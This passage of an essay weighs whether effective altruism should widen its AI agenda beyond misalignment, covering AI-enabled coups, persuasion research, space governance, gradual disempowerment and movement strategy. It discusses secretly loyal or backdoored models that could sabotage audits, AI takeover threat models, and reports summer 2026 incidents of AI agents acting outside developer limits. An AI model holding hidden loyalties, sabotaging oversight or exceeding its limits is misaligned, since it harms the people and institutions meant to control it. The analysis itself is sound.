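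Some established institutions have begun to take an interest. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, an issue of the Digital Minds Newsletter, covers a January 2026 message in which Pope Leo XIV raised concerns about "overly affectionate" chatbots. His concern was about systems that seem to have feelings, so it does not show that the Church is worried about AI systems that really have them.

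### Concentration of power

A dictator needs soldiers to fire on crowds and officials to run ministries, and any of them can refuse or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could remove this check, because a ruler with an automated army and civil service would need hardly anyone's loyalty. Alignment alone would make this worse, because a system that follows orders more faithfully is more useful to whoever gives them.

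*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought article by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses how AI could help people seize power. In Forethought's summary, leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the institutions they run. Someone could also plant an undetectable loyalty in a system, and an army might then buy a system that answers to an outsider. Finally, a small group could have sole access to the best AI for strategy, cyber-warfare and weapons design. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a coup could come before an AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily when it is helping people who already have some. A later, more capable AI could not restore the balance, because the people who had seized power would control it.

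Dominance could also come about through economic growth. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* MacAskill expects human labour to become worthless soon after AGI, while the people who can spend most on computing gain access to the greatest cognitive abilities. Growth could then widen small leads. If two economies of size 1 and 1.1 grow at the same steady rate, the larger stays 10% ahead. If instead each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that dx/dt = x², then x = 1 ÷ (1/x₀ − t), where x₀ is the starting size and t is time. When the smaller economy reaches 5, the larger is at about 9.2, and its lead has grown from 10% to 83%. No real economy could follow this formula for long, because it reaches infinity in a finite time, but it shows how a modest head start could turn into dominance.

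Many people already work to protect democracy, and MacAskill concedes that the issue is not neglected in general. He says that the ways advanced AI could make matters worse often are neglected. This supports a narrower cause than "preserving democracy", the name on the memo's list. The neglectedness argument applies to someone who can find a hidden loyalty in a military AI system, but not to someone who joins an established campaign for voting rights, though that person may still do a lot of good.

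Forethought wants an independent organization to audit AI models for sabotage and back doors, and to test whether a secretly loyal model could sabotage the audit. Companies can also write limits into a model's character. For example, Claude's constitution has a section on preserving important societal structures. Governments have paid less attention to the danger. MacAskill suggests arguing against large American data centres in autocratic countries, but in May 2025 the US unveiled a large AI project in Abu Dhabi.

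Spreading power has drawbacks too. A single project to build superintelligence could slow down without a rival overtaking it, but whoever ran it might end up running the world. MacAskill also acknowledges an argument for putting one decision-maker in charge. Suppose the future goes well only if people handle five challenges correctly, and a different group handles each one with a 50% chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is (½)⁵, or about 3%. A single ruler whose judgment was equally likely to be good on all five or bad on all five would succeed half the time. MacAskill still generally prefers spreading influence, partly because people who gain power may not use it as nobly as they expect. The arithmetic also assumes that someone with good judgment about pandemics, for example, would have good judgment about AI rights, and that nobody could correct mistakes made by the ruler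 or the groups.

### Epistemic disruption and tools for reasoning

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI can change people's minds better than skilled humans can. The preprint dates from June 2026, and a later version includes a follow-up survey from September. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to a human or an AI partner, who argued for the position in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. Afterwards they rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group, who chatted with an AI about a neutral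 subject.

The AI models beat every group of human debaters, even though the debaters chose the policy positions and had about eight paid hours to research them. The debaters included four world champions, and the best of them could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top online workers from a four-round tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
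| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers, in the same experiment, made the AI write messages about as short and as slowly as the debaters did, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

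The likely reason is the quantity of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. This is a correlation among a few groups, so it doesn't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion. More worrying, participants seemed largely unable to tell when their partner was giving them false information.

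In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity, increased the average gift by about 7p over the control group. The AI increased it by about 21p. The sums were tiny and canvassers usually work face to face, so the result might be different in doorstep fundraising.

The follow-up makes the findings less alarming. Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again five to ten months later, and 2,782 answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the chat. The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off, and nobody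 yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain it. If they do, companies whose AIs people talk to every day would have far more influence than a campaign that reaches each voter once.

Much of this would remain even if AI systems were aligned, because a system that faithfully follows instructions will argue for whatever its user wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people could become so wary of persuasion that they reject good arguments along with bad ones. They still expect AI to improve human reasoning overall. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

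Forethought suggests a tool that would collect the past claims, predictions and promises of public figures and score them against what happened. Most of the benefit would come from its effect on people who never use it, since politicians who expected an automatic check would have less reason to mislead. This deterrent works only if voters care about the score. Existing fact-checkers have little influence, mainly because few people use or trust them, and a better tool would have to overcome the same distrust.

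### Space governance

The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. A country or company that built self-copying factories in space could draw on the rest and outgrow everyone on Earth without using force. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and is still powerful because of that expansion.

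The stakes are larger beyond the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's output could accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light, enough to send one to every galaxy people could ever reach. If a star system is easier to defend than to attack, as they think likely, whoever arrives first could keep it. Aligned AI would not settle who has a right to these resources, and might help its owner take them.

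MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for acting on these remote-sounding problems now because early rules may last, though by their own reasoning many distant problems can wait for better AI. The main international agreement on space has stood for almost 60 years, and they expected major new ones by around 2027. MacAskill suggests adding a clause that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, which few governments would bother to oppose today. But a government that saw a chance to dominate the world might break a treaty it had signed when the subject seemed unimportant. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a clear legal ban would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could. That is plausible, though it depends on someone noticing the violation in time.

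Forethought proposes a think tank on AI and space, modelled on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Space companies apparently spend only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so a small institute might make a difference. Forethought set up a six-month research fellowship for three full-time scholars to find out whether such an institute is worth creating. It is much less confident about space than about its other projects, because space may become important only late in an intelligence explosion.

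### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a coup or a rebellious AI. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described how in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper that MacAskill and Moorhouse draw on. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers, so both have to give people some of what they want. As AI takes over these roles, states and companies have less reason to do so. A company might replace its accountants with AI because a rival already has, and a ministry might let AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. Each decision may be sensible and everybody may agree to it, but together they could leave people with little influence over the institutions they live under.

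This problem could arise even if every AI system were aligned with its owner, because it comes from competition among the owners. A government that kept people in jobs to preserve their influence would have a slower economy and perhaps a weaker army than one that did not. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore place the problem among the new competitive pressures of an intelligence explosion.

The obvious objection is that gradual disempowerment would be unstable. If AI systems obey people, those who notice they are losing influence can order the systems to restore it. If the systems don't obey, the problem is misalignment, and a takeover will probably follow. If they obey only a few owners, the problem is concentration of power. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a temporary stage, and people who work on it would do better to work on what it leads to.

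The objection has some force, but it depends on people being able to act together once they notice what is happening. A worker with an obedient AI assistant cannot make every company hire humans again, and a country that reverses course alone falls behind. Arms races last for decades even when all sides would prefer to stop. A temporary situation can also determine what comes next, because a population that no longer does the work or the fighting has less power to resist a coup. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the situation would last for centuries, but a weaker reason to ignore it.

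There is still little evidence for the process itself, and the argument rests mostly on incentives, but there are small signs in politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and they note that wealthy organizations could use it to replace professional persuaders. If software could do the work of a campaign's thousands of volunteers, the campaign would no longer have to keep them happy.

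People who still have leverage could use it before they lose it. Forethought proposes a coalition of machine-learning researchers who would agree to boycott any company or government project that crossed red lines, such as building AI that would help with a blatant seizure of power. These researchers are hard to replace now, but companies will need them much less once AI can do AI research. For everybody else, a reader of *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* pointed to the Foresight Institute's idea of public funds that would own shares in AI infrastructure and pay citizens a dividend. The dividend would protect people's incomes, but it would protect their influence only if they had a say in how the fund voted its shares and no government could take the fund away.

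## The case for concentrating on misalignment and takeover

Most of the problems on MacAskill's longer list can be solved only if people are still in charge. If misaligned AI has already taken control, people won't get to divide up distant star systems or decide whether AI systems may vote. People who think a takeover is likely therefore tend to see the longer list as a distraction. Two of the best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want governments to ban superintelligence and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

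Critics often complain that a wider agenda would dilute AI safety. They could mean that it would take people or money away from safety work, that politicians and researchers would pay less attention to safety, or that the public would no longer understand what safety campaigners want. Each loss would happen only under particular conditions, and a critic can be right to worry about one and wrong about the others.

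### A takeover would leave nothing else to fix

The simplest argument is that people who lose control to something far more capable than they are will probably never get it back, whereas a country can recover from a bad law or a corrupt government. Work that helps only a world run by people is therefore useful only if there is no takeover. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 90% should expect a space treaty to matter in at most one future out of ten, while for someone who puts it at 10%, the treaty could matter in nine out of ten. MacAskill concedes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that his main arguments may seem very weak to someone who thinks takeover is very likely.

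Dilution here means spending effort on futures that probably won't happen. Toby Ord pointed out in reply to the memo that a high estimate of takeover risk isn't quite enough to show that this is a real loss, because preventing a takeover is also worth less if people would waste the future anyway.

The case for concentrating on AI takeover also depends on takeover coming before the other dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that an AI-enabled coup could happen earlier, and whoever won it would then decide how carefully to build the next generation of AI. So even someone who cared only about AI takeover would have a reason to prevent that coup.

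Finally, the argument assumes that the other work does nothing to prevent a takeover, which is false for part of the list. RobertM works at Lightcone, which has built AI tools for reasoning and coordination, one of MacAskill's added causes. He commented on the memo that he does this work to make humanity more likely to survive, not to improve the world that survivors would live in. He added that a few people already work on many of the listed areas under the name of AI safety. The argument is therefore strongest against work that matters only after the danger has passed, such as deciding who owns other star systems.

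MacAskill replies that several people he has spoken to think takeover is much more likely than he does, but still agree to varying degrees that the other areas matter. He doesn't name them or give their estimates, and people who talk to him about his proposal may be unusually sympathetic to it. But if he reports their views accurately, a high estimate of takeover risk doesn't by itself lead everyone who holds it to dismiss the other areas.

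### What a friendly superintelligence would leave people to do

RobertM also thinks takeover is much more likely than MacAskill does, but he says he disagrees for a different reason. He thinks that once superintelligence exists, people will almost certainly no longer have their "hands on the wheel", whether the result is good or bad. If reformers spent five years designing protections for democracy, a friendly superintelligence could design better ones almost at once, and a hostile one would ignore theirs. Their work would have a lasting effect only if it somehow made the superintelligence friendlier.

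On this view, most of MacAskill's list matters only as a means to a friendly superintelligence. RobertM allows some exceptions. He thinks people who expect to avoid a takeover should want someone to ask whether animal torture could continue into the far future and whether anyone can reduce that risk beforehand. He expects this work to look like philosophy at first. It might examine whether terrible outcomes would be possible under coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Another reader asked why the same reasoning didn't cover digital minds and s-risks, and RobertM answered that animal welfare after superintelligence is itself part of s-risks. His answer implies that the exceptions include at least one more item on MacAskill's list.

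His view also depends on his putting little probability on futures that lose between 10% and 90% of their possible value. He first set the upper limit at 99.99%, lowered it after a short conversation, and said he hadn't considered the numbers carefully. If he is right, a good future keeps at least 90% of the possible value and a bad one at most 10%. Moving from bad to good is then worth at least 80 percentage points, while all other work combined can add at most the last 10. MacAskill expects many more futures in between, in which people avoid a takeover but still end up far from the best they could have had.

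The main weakness of RobertM's argument is that "friendly" is ambiguous. A friendly superintelligence could do good on its own initiative or do whatever its owner says. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that if a superintelligence obeys its owner, whoever controls the most advanced systems will control most of what the world can produce. Some people would then still be in control, though very few.

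RobertM could accept this about obedient AI but answer that systems won't stay obedient once they far surpass their owners. The disagreement then depends on how long people will have powerful AI that still obeys them. If that period lasts only weeks, there is little time for anyone to stage a coup or to stop one. If it lasts years, the people in charge will make decisions that shape the superintelligence itself. Another commenter replied to RobertM that work on democracy, persuasion and coups would probably help more than extra alignment work in getting through an intelligence explosion. But he said he would find the narrow view more convincing if AI weren't going to help with coordination, defence or strategy before a sudden leap in ability.

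*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that people can align or control a superintelligence. One reader objected that nobody has shown this to be possible, even in theory. If it is impossible, the wider agenda's planning for an aligned superintelligence is a waste of time, but so is technical alignment research. The objection supports the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but gives no reason to move people from AI welfare to alignment.

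### Taking people away from safety

Another commenter on the memo, cb, accepts that digital minds, AI character and macrostrategy may be about as important as AI safety, but argues that they are much harder to work on. An alignment researcher can try a method on today's models and see whether it fails, but someone who writes about the political rights of AI systems may wait decades to learn whether the advice was any good. Safety has few experienced mentors, and the newer fields have even fewer. A field's first members also teach the people who follow them, so a bad early idea can spread. For these reasons, cb thinks newcomers could easily achieve nothing or do harm, and would not want the typical extra recruit to go into these fields.

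Someone unusually wise and comfortable with confusing questions might be an exception, but cb points out that such a person would also be very valuable in safety. cb also suspects that effective altruists, cb included, overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it.

The movement's early work on AI risk supports both sides. Much like AI welfare today, it had few mentors and little feedback. It still produced a thriving field, but also some of the new laboratories that probably sped up AI.

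In practice, MacAskill and cb disagree less than they seem to. MacAskill's biggest note of caution is that the new fields can use only a limited number of people and amount of money well now. He expects that for a while some people will build the organizations and do the first research, while most pursue other careers and keep the option of switching. cb similarly suggests that people might move in three or four years if better opportunities appear by then.

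MacAskill and cb still disagree about the first people to move into the new fields, because they disagree about how much good those people would do there. Suppose 100 people enter the new fields, 40 of whom would otherwise have worked on safety and 60 on something unrelated to AI. Leaving aside what the 60 would have achieved, the move does more good than harm if people do, on average, more than 40% as much good in a new field as they would in safety. If people in the new fields do no good on average, as cb fears, every person taken from safety is a loss. If they do more good there than they would in safety, as MacAskill believes, the move does more good than harm even if all 100 come from safety. The number who leave safety therefore matters only to people whose view lies between these two.

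MacAskill replies that safety can recruit enough people without extra help. MATS and other fellowships bring people into safety steadily, while many of the added fields have almost no equivalent. Some employers also offer new safety researchers about $1 million a year, including shares. If one person turns down a job like that, someone else will probably take it, so safety loses only the difference in how well the two would do the job. Some of the people who enter the new fields would also never have joined safety. For example, a moral philosopher who starts work on AI welfare would probably not have become a machine-learning engineer instead.

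This reply is hard to reconcile with another part of the memo, where MacAskill reports that effective altruists are far more valuable in AI safety than other technical researchers are. If so, safety loses a lot when an effective altruist leaves for AI character, because the next applicant is a poor replacement. He can answer that the newer fields need an EA way of thinking even more than safety does, but then his case depends on that claim and gets little support from the large salaries.

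The routes overlap most at universities, where the same few hundred curious students might join either kind of group. MacAskill says the best argument against his view there is that AI safety groups are growing quickly, and a campus with only an EA group would miss out on that growth. He finds this argument strong but not decisive, because students take time to become useful. If a typical 20-year-old member needs three years to contribute, someone who joined in 2025 would start in 2028, when it may be too late to influence alignment. Other problems, such as how to treat AI systems, would still be open then. He would like campuses to have both kinds of group, with shared events on AGI preparedness.

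### Whether safety would lose money

Funding AI welfare or space governance would take money from safety only if both shared a budget and funders were already turning down good safety projects for lack of money. That doesn't seem to have been the situation when the memo appeared. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that the team was open to funding more work in the added areas than it received applications for, and money that nobody has applied for isn't yet reducing safety's funding. MacAskill also expects billions of dollars in new donations from people whose shares have risen with AI.

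AI companies fund much of technical safety research, but they have no reason to pay people who want to stop them. MacAskill himself says that public campaigning pays much less than technical safety work and attracts a lot more hate. If a donor moves money from a campaign against superintelligence to a think tank on space, no AI company will replace it. Campaigners therefore have the strongest reason to worry about donors spreading their money over more causes.

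### Keeping one message

Campaigners worry even more about public messaging. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, asks allies not to package superintelligence with other issues, such as AI art or drone warfare, because people who disagree about those would then be unable to work together. It cites the Cold War as a precedent. The East and the West each saw the other as a terrible threat but treated nuclear war as a separate danger, which let them set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

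Adding demands to a proposed ban on superintelligence could quickly shrink the coalition behind it. Suppose 60% of voters would support the ban, and 70% of those voters agree with each of three further demands. If their opinions on the three are independent, only about 21% of voters (0.6 × 0.7³) agree with everything. The real loss would be smaller, because people who agree with one demand are more likely to agree with the others, and people often back a package they partly dislike.

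Yudkowsky and Soares do not object to work on other AI problems, and they urge people who care about those problems to work on them. So their argument counts against MacAskill's proposal only if people must accept his whole agenda to support any part of it. It may look that way, since he wants EA to build the whole agenda into its identity, and a conservative who would sign a petition against superintelligence may leave on hearing about votes for AI systems. But if safety organizations campaign under their own names, people can support them without accepting the rest of EA's agenda. The campaigns would lose such supporters only if the public sees AI safety and EA as one movement.

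In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons to lead with the main danger, extinction. He has in mind people who fear it but talk about job losses or AI-assisted terrorism because those sound more respectable.

- Listeners notice when someone argues for a concern that isn't their real one, and they stop trusting that person.
- The disguise is probably unnecessary. Soares describes dinners where guests raised AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe everyone out.
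- Measures against deepfakes or terrorists won't stop companies from building superintelligence.
- There may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar worries to strange ones.

The point about honesty doesn't apply to MacAskill, who thinks the added problems matter in themselves, but the point about solutions does. A law against hidden loyalties in military AI might prevent a coup, but it wouldn't slow the race to superintelligence.

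Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, makes a similar complaint about attention. His organization, ControlAI, tries to inform politicians directly about the risk of extinction. He thinks most politicians and members of the public have never heard of this risk, while policy organizations act as if these people already know about it and need persuading. Alfour writes that when he explains his plan, people in AI safety usually nod and then tell him about a pet idea of their own. If he is right, a meeting with a politician who has never heard of extinction risk is a bad time to discuss AI character. Raising a second subject does much less harm once politicians know about the risk.

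Another worry is that AI safety campaigners will seem not to believe their own warnings. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035 but posts constantly about zoning reform between television appearances. People would reasonably wonder whether the threat was real. The essay accepts political work that AI safety requires, such as regulating computing power and signing treaties, but says campaigners should keep their other opinions to themselves. Concentration of power is harder to classify than zoning, because some controls on AI companies would help prevent both coups and AI takeovers.

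The essayist blames part of the polarization over climate change on activists who took up every other cause as well. This is weak evidence, because the essayist also says that the industries that stood to lose had already spent decades and billions turning climate into a left-wing cause, and more disciplined activists would have faced the same campaign. A reader offered Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, as a counterexample, since he posts about dozens of subjects and nobody doubts that he takes climate change seriously. The essayist answered that Stallman's manner had repeatedly damaged his own causes. Wei Dai, another commenter on MacAskill's memo, fears that people who build careers on solving the added problems will find it harder to admit that the world needs a pause.

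Some advocates of AI safety want a broader message. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that everyday worries may be what gets existential risk onto the agenda, and that fears about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance connect to gradual disempowerment and loss of control. It cites an NBC News poll in which American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. So many people are already unhappy about AI, mostly for reasons other than extinction.

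The American midterm elections of November 2026 showed both the strength and the limits of that approach. According to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, voters in ten states decided ballot questions about data centres, and in 44 of the 45 with complete counts they backed restrictions or rejected new projects. The campaigns were mostly about noise, electricity bills and the environment. The Center warns that the restrictions may do little against catastrophic risk, because companies can build elsewhere and improve their models without more computing power. This is close to Soares's prediction that a coalition formed around another harm would win something that doesn't stop superintelligence.

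But some winners want more than limits on data centres. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan, is among the newly elected progressives who favour measures such as a pause in AI development. It is unclear whether voters chose them for that reason, and in one poll more people cited corruption and the cost of living than AI as important to their vote. The elections are also only indirect evidence about MacAskill's agenda, since hardly anyone campaigned on AI welfare or space.

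### After the incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. Reuters' *Ten days that changed course of AI* (2026) describes what followed in September. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the pace of AI development threatened human existence, and the heads of several rival companies called for slower development. OpenAI also admitted that it was increasingly unable to control or monitor its systems.

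These events strengthen part of the case for concentrating on takeover. Misaligned behaviour in real systems used to be easier to dismiss as speculation, but developers now have to deal with it. Breaking out of limits is still far from seizing control of the world, and people who already expected such failures have less reason to raise their estimate of takeover risk than people who did not.

The same events weaken the argument that misalignment deserves attention because it is neglected. When heads of companies, politicians and journalists all worry about losing control of AI, one more effective altruist who joins them probably adds less than before. Few of these people worry about AI welfare or space governance, so the case for working on those has, if anything, improved. Someone who gives neglectedness a lot of weight could therefore move towards MacAskill's position because of the same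 incidents that moved someone else away from it.

There is little sign so far that many people have changed sides. People on both sides can support the calls to slow AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to stop, and MacAskill already favoured slowing it once AI systems start doing AI research. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), published in November, Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, called the scrutiny since the summer a chance to open up, because people are curious about the movement. He wanted to explain better how effective altruists approach hard questions and tradeoffs. That doesn't sound like a plan to drop every cause but one, though his organization supports the movement without directing it, and the movement's members may decide otherwise.

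## The case for letting AI safety carry on without effective altruism

Someone who thinks misalignment matters more than anything else can work on it without effective altruism. Some people who do so see EA as a legacy movement, and MacAskill gives a charitable version of their view in a footnote to his memo. On this view, effective altruists realized how important AI would be about ten years before everyone else, which gave them a very useful head start, but they no longer need tools for finding problems now that they have found the key problem of the time.

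On this view, EA can fade because it succeeded. That is true only if AI safety can attract good people without teaching them EA and the search for important problems is more or less over. Someone could easily believe the first and doubt the second.

### Recruiting people without the philosophy

Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team that supported the growth of longtermist EA, made the best-known argument for recruiting people directly. Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, explains that she wrote the post in July 2022 for a retreat, though MacAskill dates it to June 2022. She published it, lightly edited, in June 2023, when she held most of its conclusions more strongly.

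Many effective altruists came to AI risk by accepting first that they should use evidence to help others as much as possible, then that people in the far future count too, and then that preventing extinction is the best way to help those people. Zabel worries that this reasoning loses good people who find it too philosophical or too utilitarian. If AI might kill everybody soon, recruits don't need most of it. She would tell them that they and the people they love might die because a small group is being reckless with technology, and that trying to stop this is noble.

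Suppose 1,000 students hear the long argument, and half of the remaining students accept each of its three steps. Then 125 accept the whole argument. If the students hear only the last step, 500 accept it. The short argument is then better unless the people persuaded by the long one each do more than four times as much good. The real difference in numbers is probably smaller, because students who accept the first step are more likely to accept the others.

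People who come to AI safety through effective altruism's philosophy may well do more than those who come out of concern about extinction alone. Nick Laing, replying to Zabel, argued that lasting movements such as the campaign for civil rights had a rich philosophy behind them. He expected people to nod at a bare warning about extinction, or like it on Instagram, but not to devote their lives to the cause. Another commenter, Vanessa, had made preventing an AI catastrophe her life's mission, though she rejected longtermism and wasn't sure she counted as an effective altruist. Her example shows that such commitment is possible without the philosophy, but not how common it is. Zabel conceded that in 2022 she knew relatively few people working full time on AI or biological risks who had come for existential risk alone, though this seemed less true a year later.

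She also suspected that her readers overrated EA because it was the route they had taken and where they had done well. She asked them to imagine waking up with no memories and learning that existential risks might be close. Few would then decide that the best way to find help was to teach people EA and longtermism first. This is a good test of habit, but readers without memories would also not know that EA had already produced a surprisingly large share of the people in the field.

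Her argument from honesty is harder to assess. Zabel felt uneasy about welcoming people to a movement for doing good in general while expecting them to end up working on one particular problem. But a commenter pointed out that it is also a bit dishonest to win people over with reasons that aren't your own. Another commenter, Arepo, added that a nuclear war could kill you and everyone you love as surely as AI could, yet people focused on existential risk mostly work on dangers that might kill everybody. A recruit who joined to protect their family could reasonably feel misled on learning this.

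Zabel proposed only a medium-sized shift in recruiting for a few years. She thought EA should keep its own recruiting route open, so she was not arguing for the movement to decline.

### A professional field with its own name

Matt Reardon, who wrote *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* under the name Mjreard, wants to revive EA, but he gives a fair account of why others built a separate field. In *Effective Altruism Will Be Great Again* (March 2026), he recalls that in 2009 the movement was a few students asking their friends to live differently. Once it had tens of billions of dollars and global problems to work on, it needed offices, salaries and competent people with ordinary views. An organization can hire an accountant by paying reasonably well and not expecting its staff to be vegan, without leading the candidate from Singer's drowning child through animal welfare to the risk of nuclear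 war.

Separation also makes some conversations easier. Zabel gives the example of someone who works on policy in the US government and needs to look respectable, while other members of the same movement want to discuss openly whether insects can suffer. She also passes on a point from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, that people who believe AI matters far more tend to hold back in a group that includes people who work on malaria, because saying so feels uncooperative.

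Leaving EA would not automatically make AI safety more professional. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk formed their own intellectual community outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. A field that dropped the EA label but stayed within the same small circle would still have that problem.

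A new name does less for a field's reputation when anyone can look up the field's history. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told Wired that she doesn't identify with effective altruism and that it seemed "a bit of an outdated term". An EA Forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, contrasts this with the fact that her husband is Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, who joined Anthropic in January 2025. People can leave a movement honestly, and Amodei may never have felt part of it. But denials like this encourage journalists to look for the connection, and those who find it may trust the speaker less. Mjreard adds that clever critics will link EA with AI safety anyway, so people in the field who disparage EA also damage their own cause.

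### Whether the pendulum has swung too far

EA organizations soon moved in the direction Zabel wanted. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) noted that by November 2023 they were talking less about longtermism and more about global catastrophic risks, and that Open Philanthropy had renamed its longtermist growth team to match. Barnes mildly opposed the change. He thought it might attract more money and people but reduce long-term work on anything other than catastrophes and weaken the community's reasoning. An organizer was more enthusiastic in *AI safety field building vs EA CB*, reporting that at universities with both EA and AI safety groups, the AI safety groups drew more engagement and more people with relevant skills.

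In his 2025 memo, MacAskill wrote that Zabel's advice may have been good when she gave it. The FTX collapse and the AI boom had since pushed people much further in that direction, too far in his view. He also wrote that most of the movement's "intellectual core" seemed to have abandoned it.

She agreed about the pendulum but not that people had abandoned EA. She thought most of those people still held EA values and were working on AI risk for EA reasons, but no longer believed that spending much time on EA itself was the best way to pursue their goals. MacAskill accepted this and said it would be a shame if people mistook getting on with the work for giving up on EA.

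If Zabel is right, AI safety has kept EA's values and lost only the meetings. That can work for a while, because people who already hold the values don't need to learn them again, but new recruits do. Suppose the core has 100 members, 10% of the remaining ones leave each year, and nobody with the same outlook replaces them. After five years 59 are left, after ten years 35, and after twenty years 12. Letting EA fade therefore does little harm if AGI arrives by 2030 and a great deal if it arrives in the 2040s. Reardon makes the same complaint in *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop* (2026), writing that people who hide what moved them will never reproduce themselves.

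### Who would notice the next problem

The strongest objection to letting EA fade is that AI safety would become a technical field in which nobody asks what to work on next. OllieBase, another commenter on Zabel's post, imagined effective altruists in the early 2010s deciding that they had found the answer, telling everybody to earn money and give it to effective charities, and no longer explaining the principles behind that advice. They might then have taken much longer to notice the risks from AI.

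Zabel had already answered a version of this. She thought effective altruists were still very uncertain about strategy, but were unlikely to change their minds so much that a strong focus on existential risk would stop making sense. OllieBase found this fairly convincing because the movement's priorities had not changed much in recent years.

They have changed somewhat since. Arden Koehler pointed out in 2025 that people had only recently begun to worry about AI-enabled power grabs, and that researchers were still working out what the problem was. Reardon thinks that even the field's main tools against AI takeover, such as controls on computing power and the companies' safety policies, are weak. If he is right, AI safety still needs people who will look for better ones, whether or not they call themselves effective altruists.

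Jelle Donders, also replying to Zabel, argued that people's reasons for joining matter. Someone who joined to do the most good will switch from existential risk if a better option turns up, while someone who joined to prevent extinction has no particular reason to. Zabel partly agreed. She wrote that the wellbeing of digital minds might turn out to matter more than reducing misalignment and to conflict with it, in which case recruits who cared only about existential risk would be less helpful.

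Money and status can also pull a field away from its purpose. Mjreard compares AI safety organizations to a young politician who makes compromises to gain influence and never uses it. He met several people who had taken an introductory AI safety course from BlueDot and seemed not to know that existential risk was a concern. A reader of his essay replied that an organization may wait too long to use its influence, hire people who gradually change its aims, or start chasing the kind of status that outsiders respect. The reader guessed that chasing status was the most common problem. The evidence for all this is a few conversations, and some BlueDot graduates surely do understand the danger.

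The Centre for Effective Altruism argues in *CEA will continue to take a principles first approach to EA* that mixing people from different causes helps, because they see others with the same values reach different conclusions. According to the Centre, hundreds of people have changed what they work on as a result. The Centre runs the events where this happens, so it is not a neutral judge.

People who want EA to fade could answer that a few researchers at a place like Forethought can look for new problems without a whole movement. They could add that EA itself looks for new problems less than it used to. A reader of Reardon's post who works outside AI recalled that an earlier version of Forethought funded dozens of doctoral students, in a range of subjects, to study which problems matter most. Forethought now concentrates on the transition to superintelligence and mostly publishes work by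 its own staff. The same reader doubted that a movement could stay stable if its members valued open inquiry and also treated AI as the settled answer. This is a serious criticism of EA as it is, but it is a reason to restore the inquiry as well as a reason to leave.

AI safety could also separate from EA without EA disappearing. MacAskill himself once argued that AI safety should have its own movement, because he worried that it would take over EA, and he thought EA would still matter if AI progress slowed or the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong. Another effective altruist compared EA to a university, which still matters after its students graduate. By that analogy, it is fine for AI researchers to leave EA as long as new people keep joining.

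### Starting a new movement instead

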